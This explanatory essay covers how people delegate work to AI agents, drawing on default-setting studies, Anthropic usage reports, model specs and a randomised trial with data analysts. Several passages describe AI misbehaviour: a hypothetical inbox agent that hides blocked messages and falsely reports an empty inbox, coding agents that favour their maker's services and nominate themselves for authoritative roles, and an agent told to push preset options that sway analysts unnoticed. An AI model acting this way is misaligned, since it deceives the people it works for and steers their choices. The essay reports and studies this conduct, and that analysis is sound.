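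Savings plans with automatic escalation are closer to a repeated default, because they regularly raise the share of pay that an employee contributes unless the employee declines. In 21 such plans, Choi and colleagues found that 43% of employees accepted the increase on the first date, 36% on the second and 29% on the third. Acceptance fell much less among customers of Vanguard, a large plan administrator, from 63% to 60% over three years. Choi and colleagues suggest that the increases may have been more noticeable to employees in their own sample. If so, users should tend to abandon a default of permission prompts, since the prompts are very noticeable.

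The closest laboratory experiment is in *The impact of experience on the tendency to accept recommended defaults* (Roth, Waldman and Erev, 2024). In its second study, 165 people each made 100 choices between two options, one of them preselected, and after each choice saw what both would have paid. For one group, the default always paid slightly more. For the other, the default worked like insurance. Rejecting it usually paid one point more, but one time in ten it paid ten points less, so keeping the default was better by a tenth of a point on average.

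Acceptance of the default started at about 90%. In the insurance group it fell to 38% by the third choice and averaged 33% over the experiment, whereas people whose default always paid off kept it 89% of the time. Roth and colleagues attribute the difference to people relying on only a few past experiences. Someone who recalls five past choices has only a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of recalling at least one in which a one-in-ten loss occurred, so most of the time the insurance seems to waste a point.

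A permission prompt is insurance of this kind: it is a small inconvenience almost every time and occasionally saves a database. The experiment was a harsher test than real life because the two options swapped sides at random, so participants could recognise the safer one only because it was the default. The researchers' model predicts that if the safer option had stayed in one place, 46% would have chosen it on the hundredth trial with the default and 40% without it. That prediction is the better guide to permission settings, because manual mode always has the same name and does the same thing. It suggests that an "ask first" default loses most of its influence as people gain experience but doesn't make them less cautious.

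Another difference should speed up the decline instead. Roth and colleagues blocked the "Next" button for two seconds on every trial to reduce the time anyone could save by keeping the default, whereas in Claude Code the cautious choice is the slower one.

Auto mode has the reverse payoffs. It saves a little time on nearly every action but, in rare cases, causes a serious loss. Roth and colleagues didn't test a default like that. By their reasoning, people would mostly keep it, because few would have had a serious loss in the handful of sessions they remember.

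### A worked example

A simple formula shows what is at stake. Let *A* be the share of users who end up on an autonomous setting. A share *s*, the stickiness, keep whatever they are given. The rest choose for themselves, and a share *p* of these active choosers pick autonomy. Let *d* be 1 if the default is autonomous and 0 if it is not. Then

*A* = *s*·*d* + (1 − *s*)·*p*

Under an "ask first" default, *d* is 0 and only people who actively choose the autonomous setting use it, so *A* = (1 − *s*)·*p*. Under an "act freely" default, everyone who keeps the default also uses it, so *A* = *s* + (1 − *s*)·*p*. In this model, switching from "ask first" to "act freely" therefore raises *A* by *s*, the share of people who never choose.

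The example below is an illustration, not an estimate. Its starting values, 20% for new users and 40% for experienced ones, come from Anthropic's February study. They are shares of sessions in that study but are used here as shares of users. The values of *p* are invented.

| Users | *A* under "ask first" | Assumed *p* | Implied *s* | *A* under "act freely" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
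| Experienced, same taste for autonomy | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Experienced, more taste for autonomy | 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Experienced, all choosers want autonomy | 0.40 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

If half of the users who actively choose a setting want autonomy, regardless of experience, the new default affects newcomers three times as much as experienced users, and newcomers end up delegating more. That would be worrying because newcomers know least about what can go wrong.

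The prediction changes if *p* grows with experience. If *p* is 0.8, experienced users are nearly as sticky as new ones, and switching the default raises their rate to 90%. If *p* is 1, they are exactly as sticky as new users, and the whole rise from 20% to 40% comes from a change in what people want. The February figures fit every row equally well, so the stickiness of experienced users could be anywhere from zero to 0.6.

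The stickiness of 0.60 in the top row is high compared with other studies. The same subtraction gives 0.49 for Madrian and Shea's company and implies that about 73% of active choosers there wanted to save. It gives 0.23 for the German pension reform and 0.27 for the average yes-or-no study in Jachimowicz and colleagues. At 0.27, a new default would take newcomers from 20% to 47%, which is more than double but well below the 80% predicted at 0.60.

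The formula also assumes that people are equally likely to keep either default, but the evidence on repeated inconvenience gives good reason to doubt this. Suppose that only 20% of experienced users would stay in "ask first" without ever choosing a setting, but 60% would stay in "act freely" that way. With *p* at 0.5, changing the default from "ask first" to "act freely" would raise the share of these users in "act freely" from 0.40 to 0.80, rather than the 0.60 in the table. A developer that measured stickiness under the old default, when prompts were driving people to switch, would badly underestimate how many would stay in the new one.

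### Data that would settle it

Anthropic could probably use its records to separate *s* from *p*, because it changed the default for different customers at different times. The obvious design, which copies Madrian and Shea, would compare people who first used Claude Code on a Pro, Max or Team plan in the weeks before 14 August with people who started in the weeks after. The measure would be the share of each group in auto mode once each person has reached, say, a fiftieth session. If stickiness is the same in both directions, *s* is the later group's share minus the earlier group's, and *p* is the earlier group's share divided by (1 − *s*).

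Enterprise customers kept the old default until late September, so they can serve as a check. If their use of auto mode also jumped in August, something other than the default was responsible, such as a better model or publicity around the announcement. The check is imperfect because administrators at large companies restrict what their staff can select. The end of classifier charges on the other plans would also have made auto mode more attractive to people who do choose, so some of the jump on those plans would be a rise in *p* that looks like stickiness.

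If stickiness differs between the two defaults, there are three unknowns but only two measured shares, so the comparison needs one more group. A random sample of new users could get a choice screen with no preset, where they have to pick a mode before they start. The share who pick auto mode is a direct measure of *p*. The stickiness of "ask first" is then 1 − *A*/*p*, where *A* is the share in auto mode under that default. The stickiness of "act freely" is (*A* − *p*)/(1 − *p*), where *A* is instead the share in auto mode under "act freely".

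Following the same people over time would show whether *p* really grows with experience, which the February study's comparison of different users could not.

The mode somebody uses is also an imperfect measure of how much work they hand over. *Defaults are not a panacea* reports that countries that presume consent to organ donation had consent rates 3 to 25 times higher than countries where people must sign up, but donation rates only 1.16 to 1.56 times higher, since doctors, families and hospitals also affect what happens. Similarly, a programmer in auto mode may still give the agent small tasks and read every line it writes. To measure delegation, the data would need to include the size of the tasks and how often people changed or threw away the result.

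The average share of people who keep a default could also hide differences in who keeps it. *Automatic enrollment with a 12 percent default contribution rate* examines a savings plan whose default suited few employees, because the employer matched only contributions above 12%. Employees who stayed at the default earned about a third less than would be predicted from the relationship between pay and contribution rates among their colleagues. The study offers the explanation that some people find it harder to make an active choice at all. Low income is not the same as inexperience with software, but that explanation could also apply to inexperienced users. For the Claude apps, the figure to look for is therefore how many people who have never written a program keep the default setting.

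## What usage data show about automation, and whether products or models drive it

Autonomy settings are only one part of a product. In a chat window, the user regains control after every reply, whereas Claude Code can read files, write code and correct its own mistakes before the user gives another instruction. Usage records can show whether people delegate more work in one kind of product than in another. The fullest public record is probably the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports begun in February 2025. For these reports, Claude reads a sample of conversations and labels each one by its task and by how the person and the model shared the work. Anthropic's researchers see only the totals.

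*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) defines five patterns of sharing work between a user and Claude. Two are automation, in which the user hands over a whole task with little input, and three are augmentation, in which the user and Claude work on the task together. The insurance clerk could use all five in one morning.

| Group | Pattern | What the clerk does |
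|---|---|---|
| Automation | Directive | Tells Claude to write a letter refusing a claim, and takes the result |
| Automation | Feedback loop | Tells Claude to write the letter, then to make it shorter |
| Augmentation | Task iteration | Works through several drafts with Claude, rewriting parts herself |
| Augmentation | Learning | Asks what an unfamiliar clause in the policy means |
| Augmentation | Validation | Asks Claude to check an assessment that she wrote |

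Feedback loops and task iteration are hard to tell apart. Anthropic's example of a feedback loop is a user who asks for an edit to an email and then wants it more casual, which another reader might easily call iteration. The labels also don't reflect what is at stake. Translating a menu counts as automation, while a long discussion in which Claude talks someone into a legal strategy counts as augmentation, even though the user hands over far more judgement in the discussion.

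### The automation share since 2025

The table gives the overall shares from five reports. A dash means that the report's main text has no overall figure.

| Report | Data from | Chat: automation | Chat: augmentation | API: automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | December 2024 to January 2025 | 41% | 56% | Not studied |
| September 2025 | August 2025 | 49% | 47% | 77% |
| January 2026 | November 2025 | 45% | 52% | Still dominant |
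| March 2026 | February 2026 | – | 53% | Sharply lower |
| June 2026 | Spring 2026 | – | – | – |

The top row uses the figures in Anthropic's January 2026 report. The original February report gave 43% and 57%, probably because it left out conversations that fit neither group. The 53% for February 2026 comes from the trade publication PPC Land.

Much of the reported change in chat automation in 2025, an eight-point rise followed by a four-point fall, may come from the measurement. For the September report, Anthropic switched the labelling model from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4. When Appel and colleagues ran the older model on the August conversations, automation came out at 45% instead of 49%, a difference as large as the whole fall between August and November. Directive use still rose clearly with the older model, so people probably did delegate more in August than in January, though by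 less than the published figures suggest.

The API figures stop being comparable soon after the series begins. In August 2025, 77% of API records showed automation and only 12% augmentation, as one would expect when many records come from software that sends Claude a task and passes on the result with nobody watching. Anthropic's March 2026 report then found that automation in the API had "decreased sharply". This probably reflects a change in the sample rather than companies starting to collaborate with Claude by hand. Claude Code had come to supply a large share of the API sample, and it splits a coding job into many small calls, which the labeller treats as separate tasks. Anthropic also reports that augmentation in the API rose only slightly, so many more records must have fallen into neither group, as one would expect of fragments in which no user appears.

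In June 2026 Anthropic replaced its one-week samples with continuous sampling and began reporting chat together with Cowork, its agent for office work. These changes would have made an overall share hard to compare with earlier ones, even if Anthropic had published one.

The users changed as well. Between November and February, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of chat conversations and personal use rose from 35% to 42%, partly because students were on holiday and partly because more casual users signed up. Meanwhile, programmers, who had the most work to delegate, moved work from the chat window to Claude Code, so the automation share in chat could stay flat while delegation grew a great deal overall.

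The automation share also doesn't measure how much users let Claude decide. Anthropic scores that separately, and in February 2026 the average autonomy score in chat rose while augmentation also rose slightly. People were apparently collaborating with Claude slightly more often and leaving more of the decisions to it.

Anthropic has explained rises and falls in automation differently. When automation rose, Appel and colleagues suggested better models, growing trust or a change in who was using Claude. When it fell, Anthropic pointed to new product features, including file creation and memory that lasts between conversations. There is little evidence for any of these explanations beyond timing. But Claude presumably did not get worse between August and November, so if the fall was real, something other than the model's ability caused it.

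### The same model in two products

Anthropic's June 2026 report makes a more direct comparison, using Claude's ratings of how much it had decided for itself in each conversation, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Apps, games and presentations scored high because they leave many choices open, while calculations and translations scored low because the request largely determines the answer.

Claude Code sessions scored an average of 0.37 points higher than chat and Cowork conversations. They scored higher for 26 of the 31 kinds of output Anthropic compared, and the difference for scripts and code snippets was 0.53 points.

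There are two ways such a gap can arise. People might use Claude Code for more open-ended work, or they might give Claude more freedom on the same work. The usual method for separating them compares scores within each kind of output and then compares how common each kind is. For output type *k*, let *c* and *h* be the average scores in Claude Code and in chat, and let *u* and *v* be the shares of conversations that produce that output in each. With *w* as the average of the two shares and *m* as the average of the two scores, the gap is

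gap = Σ *wₖ*(*cₖ* − *hₖ*) + Σ *mₖ*(*uₖ* − *vₖ*)

The first sum is the part due to more freedom on the same kind of output, and the second is the part due to a different mix of outputs.

Here is an invented example with only translations and websites.

| | Chat | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Translations: share and score | 80%, 2.0 | 70%, 2.2 |
| Websites: share and score | 20%, 3.0 | 30%, 3.3 |
| Average score | 2.20 | 2.53 |

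The gap is 0.33. The first sum is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.3, or about 0.23, and the second is about 0.11 (the two add up to 0.33 before rounding). Greater freedom on the same outputs therefore accounts for roughly two thirds of the gap.

Anthropic found about the same proportions in its real data. Around two thirds of the 0.37 points, or 0.25, came from people handing over the same tasks more fully, and the rest came from the mix of outputs. The difference is clearest for blog posts and articles, where the median conversation in chat and Cowork took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt.

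Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model in explaining Claude Code's higher score. Opus, a more capable and more expensive class of model than Sonnet, served 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. When Anthropic compared only conversations that ran on Sonnet, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher, which is about 70% of the original gap.

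The two results overlap, so adding them together would double-count part of the gap. The 0.26-point gap among Sonnet users still includes the effect of any differences in their outputs. If the mix of outputs also explains a third of that gap, which is only a guess, about 0.17 points would remain for people who used the same class of model to make the same kind of thing, a little under half of the original gap.

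It is also hard to judge how large a gap of 0.37 points is. The scale spans four points, so the gap covers about 9% of it, but the comparison doesn't include the spread of scores, which would show whether that is a lot. The blog posts suggest that a small difference in score can accompany a very large difference in how people work.

The data come from the spring of 2026, so the August switch to auto mode can't have caused the gap, although some users had already loosened the settings themselves. More likely causes are the features that make Claude Code an agent, such as access to a folder of files and the ability to run a program, read the error and try again. A chat user has to paste in the file and report the error, and each step adds another round to the conversation.

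The finding concerns one gap between two sets of products over a few months, when all the models involved were already good enough to work as agents, so it does not show that only products matter. A much weaker model would fail partway through a long task, and few people would give it one. Better models may have made Claude Code possible, and the product then affected how much of the models' ability people used.

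### Who opens Claude Code

The 0.37 points can't be read as a causal effect, because people choose which product to open. Someone who wants to think through a blog post opens a chat, while someone who already has the notes, a style guide and a clear idea of the result can give all of it to Claude Code in one prompt. Both conversations produce a blog post, so they count as the same kind of output. The second person might have written one long prompt even in chat.

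Comparing only Sonnet conversations may introduce a new difference between the users being compared. In February 2026, paid chat accounts used Opus for 51% of their conversations, although Sonnet was the default, so the 10% figure for chat as a whole suggests that most chat conversations came from free accounts. A Sonnet-only comparison could therefore mostly compare free chat users with Claude Code users who pay for access and chose the cheaper model.

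Anthropic linked the survey answers of about 9,700 Claude users to samples of their sessions and found that people differ in how readily they delegate. Women, who made up only 12% of the sample, had an automation share 7.3 percentage points lower than men in similar occupations, and the share of their sessions in Claude Code was 6.3 points lower. The survey can't show whether people who like to stay involved avoid Claude Code or whether using chat keeps them involved. People who automate more also think AI can do more of their job, but they may have learned this by delegating or delegated because they already believed it.

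In the March report, people who had signed up at least six months earlier were more likely to iterate with Claude and much less likely to give it directive tasks. But Anthropic's February study of autonomy found that experienced users of Claude Code approved actions automatically more often. The two studies measure different things, since a programmer can let every command run and still argue with Claude about the design. Still, the contrast is evidence against the idea that people delegate more in every product as they get used to AI, which Anthropic had suggested in 2025 and partly withdrew in March.

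Anthropic could get closer to an answer with data it already has. The survey sampled up to 20 sessions per person across chat, Cowork and Claude Code, so researchers could compare the same person's sessions in different products. This would remove stable differences between people, but each person would still have chosen the product to suit the job. An experiment would solve that problem by recruiting volunteers who use both chat and Claude Code and randomly assigning each task they are about to start to one of the two. A difference in autonomy would then be an effect of the product, at least for people willing to take part.

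The reverse comparison, which holds the product fixed and changes the model, has so far produced only weak evidence. An earlier Anthropic study of the company's own engineers found that the number of actions Claude Code took before it needed human input rose from about 10 to about 20 within six months. Better models may explain this, but the engineers could also have loosened their settings or learned to write fuller instructions. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used a better design, comparing Claude Code conversations from a few weeks before and after a model release. Its early results suggest that newer models save users considerably more time, but a faster assistant can save hours without acting more autonomously if the user still makes every decision.

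### What outside researchers found

METR's study is one of three that outside groups ran on Anthropic's data in 2026. Anthropic published early results in August and said the project was probably the first of its kind at an AI company. Each group wrote its own questions, and Claude answered them for about 250,000 conversations from April and May.

The Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford University studied how people divide work with Claude in chat. In almost three-quarters of conversations, people led the work and used Claude as an assistant, and they mostly reworked its output before using it. But in more than half of conversations, people delegated consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such work to themselves. Requests for professional guidance, particularly on legal and financial questions,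 were the most likely to be consequential.

The automation share can miss cases where people defer to Claude's judgment. A person can direct the whole conversation and still take Claude's word on whether to sign a lease. In the Economic Index, asking about the lease would probably count as learning, and therefore as augmentation.

The third group, the Human Information Processing Lab at the University of Oxford, studied how people feel during conversations. Its early results have little to do with delegation, but the study does show that the method is fragile. Anthropic deleted all the answers to one question because it strongly suspected that a badly worded prompt had produced misleading categories.

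Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains how this can happen. If a question requires a judgement about every conversation, Claude will make one even when the conversation contains no relevant evidence. Asked about each user's attitude to running, it might decide that somebody who wants book recommendations dislikes exercise. Outside researchers can't catch such errors because they never see the conversations. They tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked there misled Claude on Anthropic's data, which contains less casual and creative writing.

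The Economic Index relies on the same kind of labelling, though it leaves some conversations outside both groups, which makes guessing less necessary. METR found that Claude's estimates of how long tasks take correlated with developers' actual times, but this doesn't show that Claude can tell a feedback loop from task iteration or rate its own autonomy correctly. Having people label a sample of conversations, with the users' consent, would test this directly.

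Anthropic says the groups could publish findings it didn't like. Its review rights covered privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, though its own team made the final decision on what data to share. The greater limitation is that the samples included only people on the Free, Pro and Max plans. They left out Team, Enterprise and API customers, so they provide little evidence about what businesses delegate.

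Conversation logs don't record what users do with the output afterwards. As HR Dive notes, Anthropic's first Economic Index report gave the example of a user who has Claude write a whole memo and then edits it alone. The conversation counts as automation, although the finished memo is joint work. Conversely, a user may go through ten drafts with Claude and then send the eleventh without reading it. Nobody knows how often either happens, so the true amount of delegation could be higher or lower than the labels indicate.

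### Other companies' users

OpenAI and Microsoft have published studies of their own users, but they categorize usage differently. OpenAI's 2025 study *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, covers consumer accounts. People asked for information or advice in 49% of messages, asked ChatGPT to produce something in 40%, and did neither in 11%. Among work-related messages, 56% were requests to produce something.

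That 56% is not comparable to Anthropic's automation share, though the two figures are close. About two thirds of the writing requests to ChatGPT were to change text the user had supplied, and Anthropic might label many of those as task iteration. Chatterji and colleagues also found that requests for information and advice were growing faster than requests to produce something. One would expect the opposite if people were steadily handing over more whole tasks in chat.

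Kiran Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft examined 200,000 conversations from 2024 with the company's Copilot chatbot. They labelled what the user was trying to do separately from what the AI did. For example, someone trying to repair a printer gets an explanation from the AI and does the repair themselves. In 40% of conversations, the two sets of activities didn't overlap. Anthropic's labels wouldn't capture this distinction, since they describe how the user and Claude interact, not who ends up doing the work.

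All three companies study their own customers and gain from showing that people find their products useful. Anthropic's sample also heavily overrepresents programmers, who make up about 30% of its survey respondents but 4% of American workers. Still, all three studies find that a lot of chatbot use is advice and joint work. None of them compares the same people doing the same task with two companies' products, so they can't show whether OpenAI's or Anthropic's design leads people to delegate more.

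### What employers decide

Businesses make many of their choices about delegation outside their conversations with AI, so usage logs don't record them. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), published in November, draws on 66 interviews that the company's economists conducted at 58 American firms that use Claude. The firms included AI start-ups, trucking companies and law firms. Faisal (2026), in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, notes that the researchers chose them for variety, not to represent the economy. All were paying customers, so the sample excludes firms that tried Claude and stopped using it.

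The interviewees said that the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising people's roles around it. According to a Chinese account of the interviews, Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), two thirds of the firms were hiring less because of AI and nine had cut outside contractors, but only two had eliminated jobs and laid people off because of automation.

Law firms are the clearest example of deployers, rather than developers, deciding how AI is used. Claude can now write first drafts of some legal documents, work that used to teach junior lawyers the trade. Some firms now have junior and senior lawyers review Claude's drafts together so that the juniors still develop judgement, an arrangement the firms chose without Anthropic. A usage study would probably label the drafting as directive automation, even though two people check the result.

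Employees also decide for themselves how much work to give AI, and some hide it. One executive found that staff didn't want to say Claude was saving them ten hours a week, because they hoped to spend the time walking their dogs. Their reluctance was reasonable, since among the uses with a clear benefit, 55% raised the firm's output and only 7% directly helped the employee. Other workers delegated more than their colleagues liked, sending them long AI-written messages that took seconds to produce and many minutes to decipher. Staff reports to employers are therefore likely to omit some of the work people hand to AI.

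*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), the company's study of its own workforce, reports that by August interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Even for non-technical staff, reading everything their agents wrote would take half the working week. Staff can't review all of it, so someone has to decide which parts to leave unread.

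*'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives further figures from the same study. Agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person, although some of that time may come from sessions people left open while they did something else. The share of interactive sessions that employees devoted to managing agents, rather than to the work itself, rose from 10% to 22%. One employee described an "eternal pressure at Anthropic to move as fast as possible".

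Few employers resemble Anthropic, which builds and sells the agents and has strong reasons to use them heavily. Its staff would probably delegate a lot of work to them whatever the default settings were.

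## How models behave when the user has not said what to do

Employers decide which jobs to give an AI, and users can choose a product and an autonomy setting, but these choices leave most details of a task open. Someone who connects an agent to an email account and types "clear my inbox" hasn't told it whether to archive or delete the messages, whether an unpaid invoice counts as clutter, or whether to answer people waiting for a reply. The model then relies on defaults it acquired in training about when to ask, what to refuse and which option to recommend.

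Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes putting Claude in ambiguous situations during training and rewarding it for pausing instead of making an assumption. Suppose Claude is filing receipts from a business trip and the expense system rejects a hotel bill for exceeding a nightly limit. Claude doesn't know the limit, so it might ask whether to look up the expense policy before it tries again. An agent that never stopped to ask would sometimes do the wrong thing, though stopping at every such gap would make it nearly useless.

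Anthropic found that Claude asks more questions on complex tasks than on simple ones, and cites this as evidence that the training works. The evidence is weak because complex tasks contain more ambiguities, so a model without this training might also ask more questions about them. A better test would compare Claude with and without the training on the same tasks. Product settings can also discourage Claude from asking questions, as auto mode does in Claude Code.

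### One inbox under three sets of rules

OpenAI describes the behaviour it wants in a public document called the Model Spec. In the version of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) tells the model to obey deployers and users unless an instruction falls into a category that requires a refusal or a safer partial answer. It treats honest mistakes as a separate risk, and tells the model to limit the damage from them by controlling side effects, expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to decide for themselves.

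For longer tasks, the Spec uses the idea of a "scope of autonomy", an understanding between the user and the agent about which smaller goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it should stop for approval. The product's design can fix the scope in advance, or the agent can agree on it with the user. OpenAI adds in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling their effects on the real world.

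An agent that followed these rules would probably start on the inbox without asking. It could archive old newsletters and delivery notices, because the user can easily restore them, and then list what it had moved. It should ask before permanently deleting four thousand messages. It should also ask before replying to anyone, since the user can't unsend a reply that somebody has read.

Anthropic's constitution leads to much the same behaviour, but discusses delays in more detail. If Claude stops a long task to ask a question, hours may pass before anyone sees it. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to look for ways to ask while it carries on with other work, or to make choices that are clear and reversible. It wants Claude to be especially careful just before a destructive action, when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay. For example, Claude might archive the obvious clutter, send the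 user a list of twenty doubtful messages, and keep sorting while it waits for an answer.

The constitution also lets deployers and users switch some behaviours on or off. A user can ask Claude to swear, to give harsh feedback, or to stop suggesting professional help when discussing personal troubles, provided there is no sign of danger. Deployers can change more. For example, a company that sells an email-tidying app could tell Claude that "clear" always means "archive" and that users can't change this. Someone who asked that app to delete everything would then get a different result from someone who typed the same words into Anthropic's own app, even though both run on the same model. Anthropic wants Claude to tell users what it can't help with, whatever the deployer prefers, so that they know to look elsewhere.

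Microsoft has proposed a stricter order of priorities in Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft published on 14 September 2026. It covers only Microsoft's in-house models, known as MAI (Gibson, 2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts for the company's future models in an interview carried by Deccan Chronicle (2026, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*). The 37-page draft is meant to guide models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*), so nobody can yet test a model trained on it.

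THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down and must fail a task rather than work around a rule.

Suppose the user's employer blocks staff from deleting any message from a client. An agent could try to get around the block by forwarding those messages to another account, hiding them in an obscure folder and reporting an empty inbox. Under Microsoft's draft, it should leave them where they are and tell the user that the job is unfinished. It should also stop if the user presses stop after the first three hundred messages, even if that leaves the inbox half sorted.

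OpenAI and Anthropic are unlikely to approve of the hidden folder either. The more important difference is how much each company leaves to the model's judgement. A fixed ranking is easy to test, because a researcher can give the model a hundred blocked tasks and count the workarounds. It is less useful for the newsletters, where no rule is at stake and the user mainly wants to avoid answering forty questions. Weighing the inconvenience of a pause against the harm of a mistake works better in that case, but it is harder to check afterwards whether the model weighed them correctly.

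### Confirmations in agents that browse and buy

Developers build some of these principles into agents that use websites on a person's behalf. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it said it had trained the model to ask permission before taking actions with real-world consequences, such as making a purchase. For some tasks, including sending email, the user had to keep watching while the agent worked. The agent refused high-risk tasks such as bank transfers, even if the user was willing to approve them.

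Google described a similar list for Gemini in Chrome, its browser agent, in December 2025. The agent asks before it completes a purchase or payment, sends a message, or signs in with a saved password. It also asks before it opens a sensitive site, such as a bank's or one with medical information. A second model checks whether each proposed action fits the user's request. Google keeps web content away from this model so that a hostile page can't influence it, much as Anthropic does with the classifier in Claude Code.

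In the Claude apps, users can set each kind of action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". Someone might let Claude read their calendar freely but require approval before it sends an invitation.

These lists are inadequate for managing an inbox. An agent that asks before sending a message, but not before archiving or deleting one, would let the user veto a two-line reply but could delete an invoice without asking. Purchases and sent messages are easy to list because they look much the same on every site, but whether a deletion matters depends on what the message was, and only the model can judge that at the time.

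Confirmation rules are firmer when software enforces them than when they depend on the model's training. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the software blocks a command until the user clicks to approve it. A model trained to ask for confirmation does so only if it recognises that an action is consequential, and it may fail to recognise this on an unfamiliar website, where a button marked "continue" can place an order.

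Developers have since both loosened and tightened the limits on their agents. OpenAI's Atlas browser, launched in October 2025, let the agent act on sites where the user was already signed in, so a mistake could affect much more. OpenAI added restrictions at the same time. The agent couldn't download files or install extensions, and it paused on certain financial sites unless the user was watching. Users could also run it signed out of their accounts. Google added its second model before it opened automatic browsing to paying American subscribers in January 2026. Anthropic loosened its limits when it made auto mode the default in most Claude apps.

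An agent also asks for confirmation late in the process. By the time it asks "Buy this kettle for $45?", it has already passed over the other kettles. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, varied prices, ratings and psychological nudges in an online shop and found that agents' choices shifted predictably and substantially. They call the agents "strongly biased choosers". A user approving the purchase can check the price and the delivery date, but can't tell whether the agent chose the kettle because of a "bestseller" badge.

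### Which option the model prefers

Some of a model's preferences favour the company that built it. *The Quiet Bundling* describes experiments in which coding agents had to choose whose AI service a new program should call. When told that Anthropic's Claude would be the better choice, OpenAI's agent Codex mostly switched to it. Claude kept choosing Anthropic's service about as often as before, even when told that OpenAI's was better.

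In another experiment from the same series, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex to design evaluation systems for 30 scenarios, in areas such as election certification, contract arbitration and patent examination. Each model tended to nominate itself for the most authoritative role.

OpenAI has publicly committed to optimising its models' answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue. But a model could still favour its maker's products without anyone at the company having intended it, perhaps because its training data contained more examples of that company's software. The effect on the customer is the same whether or not the bias was intended. A small firm that asks an agent to build a chatbot may sign up with one supplier for years because of a choice that nobody at the firm noticed.

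### Fifty analysts and a coin

Showing that models have preferences is easier than showing that people adopt them. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, which Anthropic published on 27 October 2026, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin used a randomised trial at the company to test whether people do. They started from the common assumption, set out in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), that when an expert works with an agent, the agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert still decides what to measure and how to interpret it.

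The researchers recruited 61 professional data analysts, according to *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Fifty worked with an agent, and eleven chose to work without one. All had passed a test on causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies whether one thing causes another.

Each analyst spent about an hour with Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, on data from an invented farming cooperative. About 40% of its members had signed up for a paid advisory service. The cooperative's board wanted to subsidise the service if it raised productivity by around 3% to 4%, and close it otherwise. The board hadn't defined productivity, so the analysts had to. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the five decisions, each with two defensible options.

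| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| Method of comparison | Compare farms' results, adjusting for differences between them | Compare how much farms changed over time |
| Farms covered | The full membership | Only farms that enrolled |
| Weighting | By each farm's production | Every farm equally |
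| Recommendation | Discontinue the service | Roll it out |

A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each analyst and each decision. The agent was instructed to make the best honest case for that option, but to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way. The analysts didn't know that the agent had been told which option to favour.

On the first four decisions, analysts chose the agent's side 86% of the time. A coin flip determined which side the agent favoured, so analysts would have chosen that side about 50% of the time if the agent had no influence. The paper also reports the result as a 72-point effect, the difference between the roughly 86% of analysts who chose an option when their agent favoured it and the 14% who chose it when their agent favoured the alternative.

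KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that in 77% of decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Many analysts probably had no opinion to give up. KIberblick compares this to anchoring, the tendency for the first figure or proposal in a discussion to pull later ones towards it.

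The agent also changed analysts' minds, so anchoring can't be the whole explanation. Of the analysts who had already taken a side, 60% switched when the agent disagreed with them. The estimated effect of the agent's preference on switching in the trial was 53 percentage points, which implies that only about 7% switched when the agent agreed with them.

The agent influenced the analysts by presenting one side and rarely explaining why a competent analyst might prefer the other. A human consultant with a favourite method does the same, although clients usually know consultants have favourites. None of the analysts suspected that somebody had chosen the agent's position in advance. Alex Imas of Google DeepMind called the result classic subliminal manipulation, according to 凤凰网. That goes too far, because the agent argued openly, in text the analysts read, and had instructions to be honest.

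The trial also does not show that the analysts made worse decisions, since both options were reasonable every time. Someone with an hour to analyse a fictional cooperative might reasonably accept a good argument and move on. A coin flip decided most of the analysis, but Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or simply went along.

### What the analysts said afterwards

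When the researchers asked the analysts to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Yet the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Analysts who had followed the agent every time were as confident as the others.

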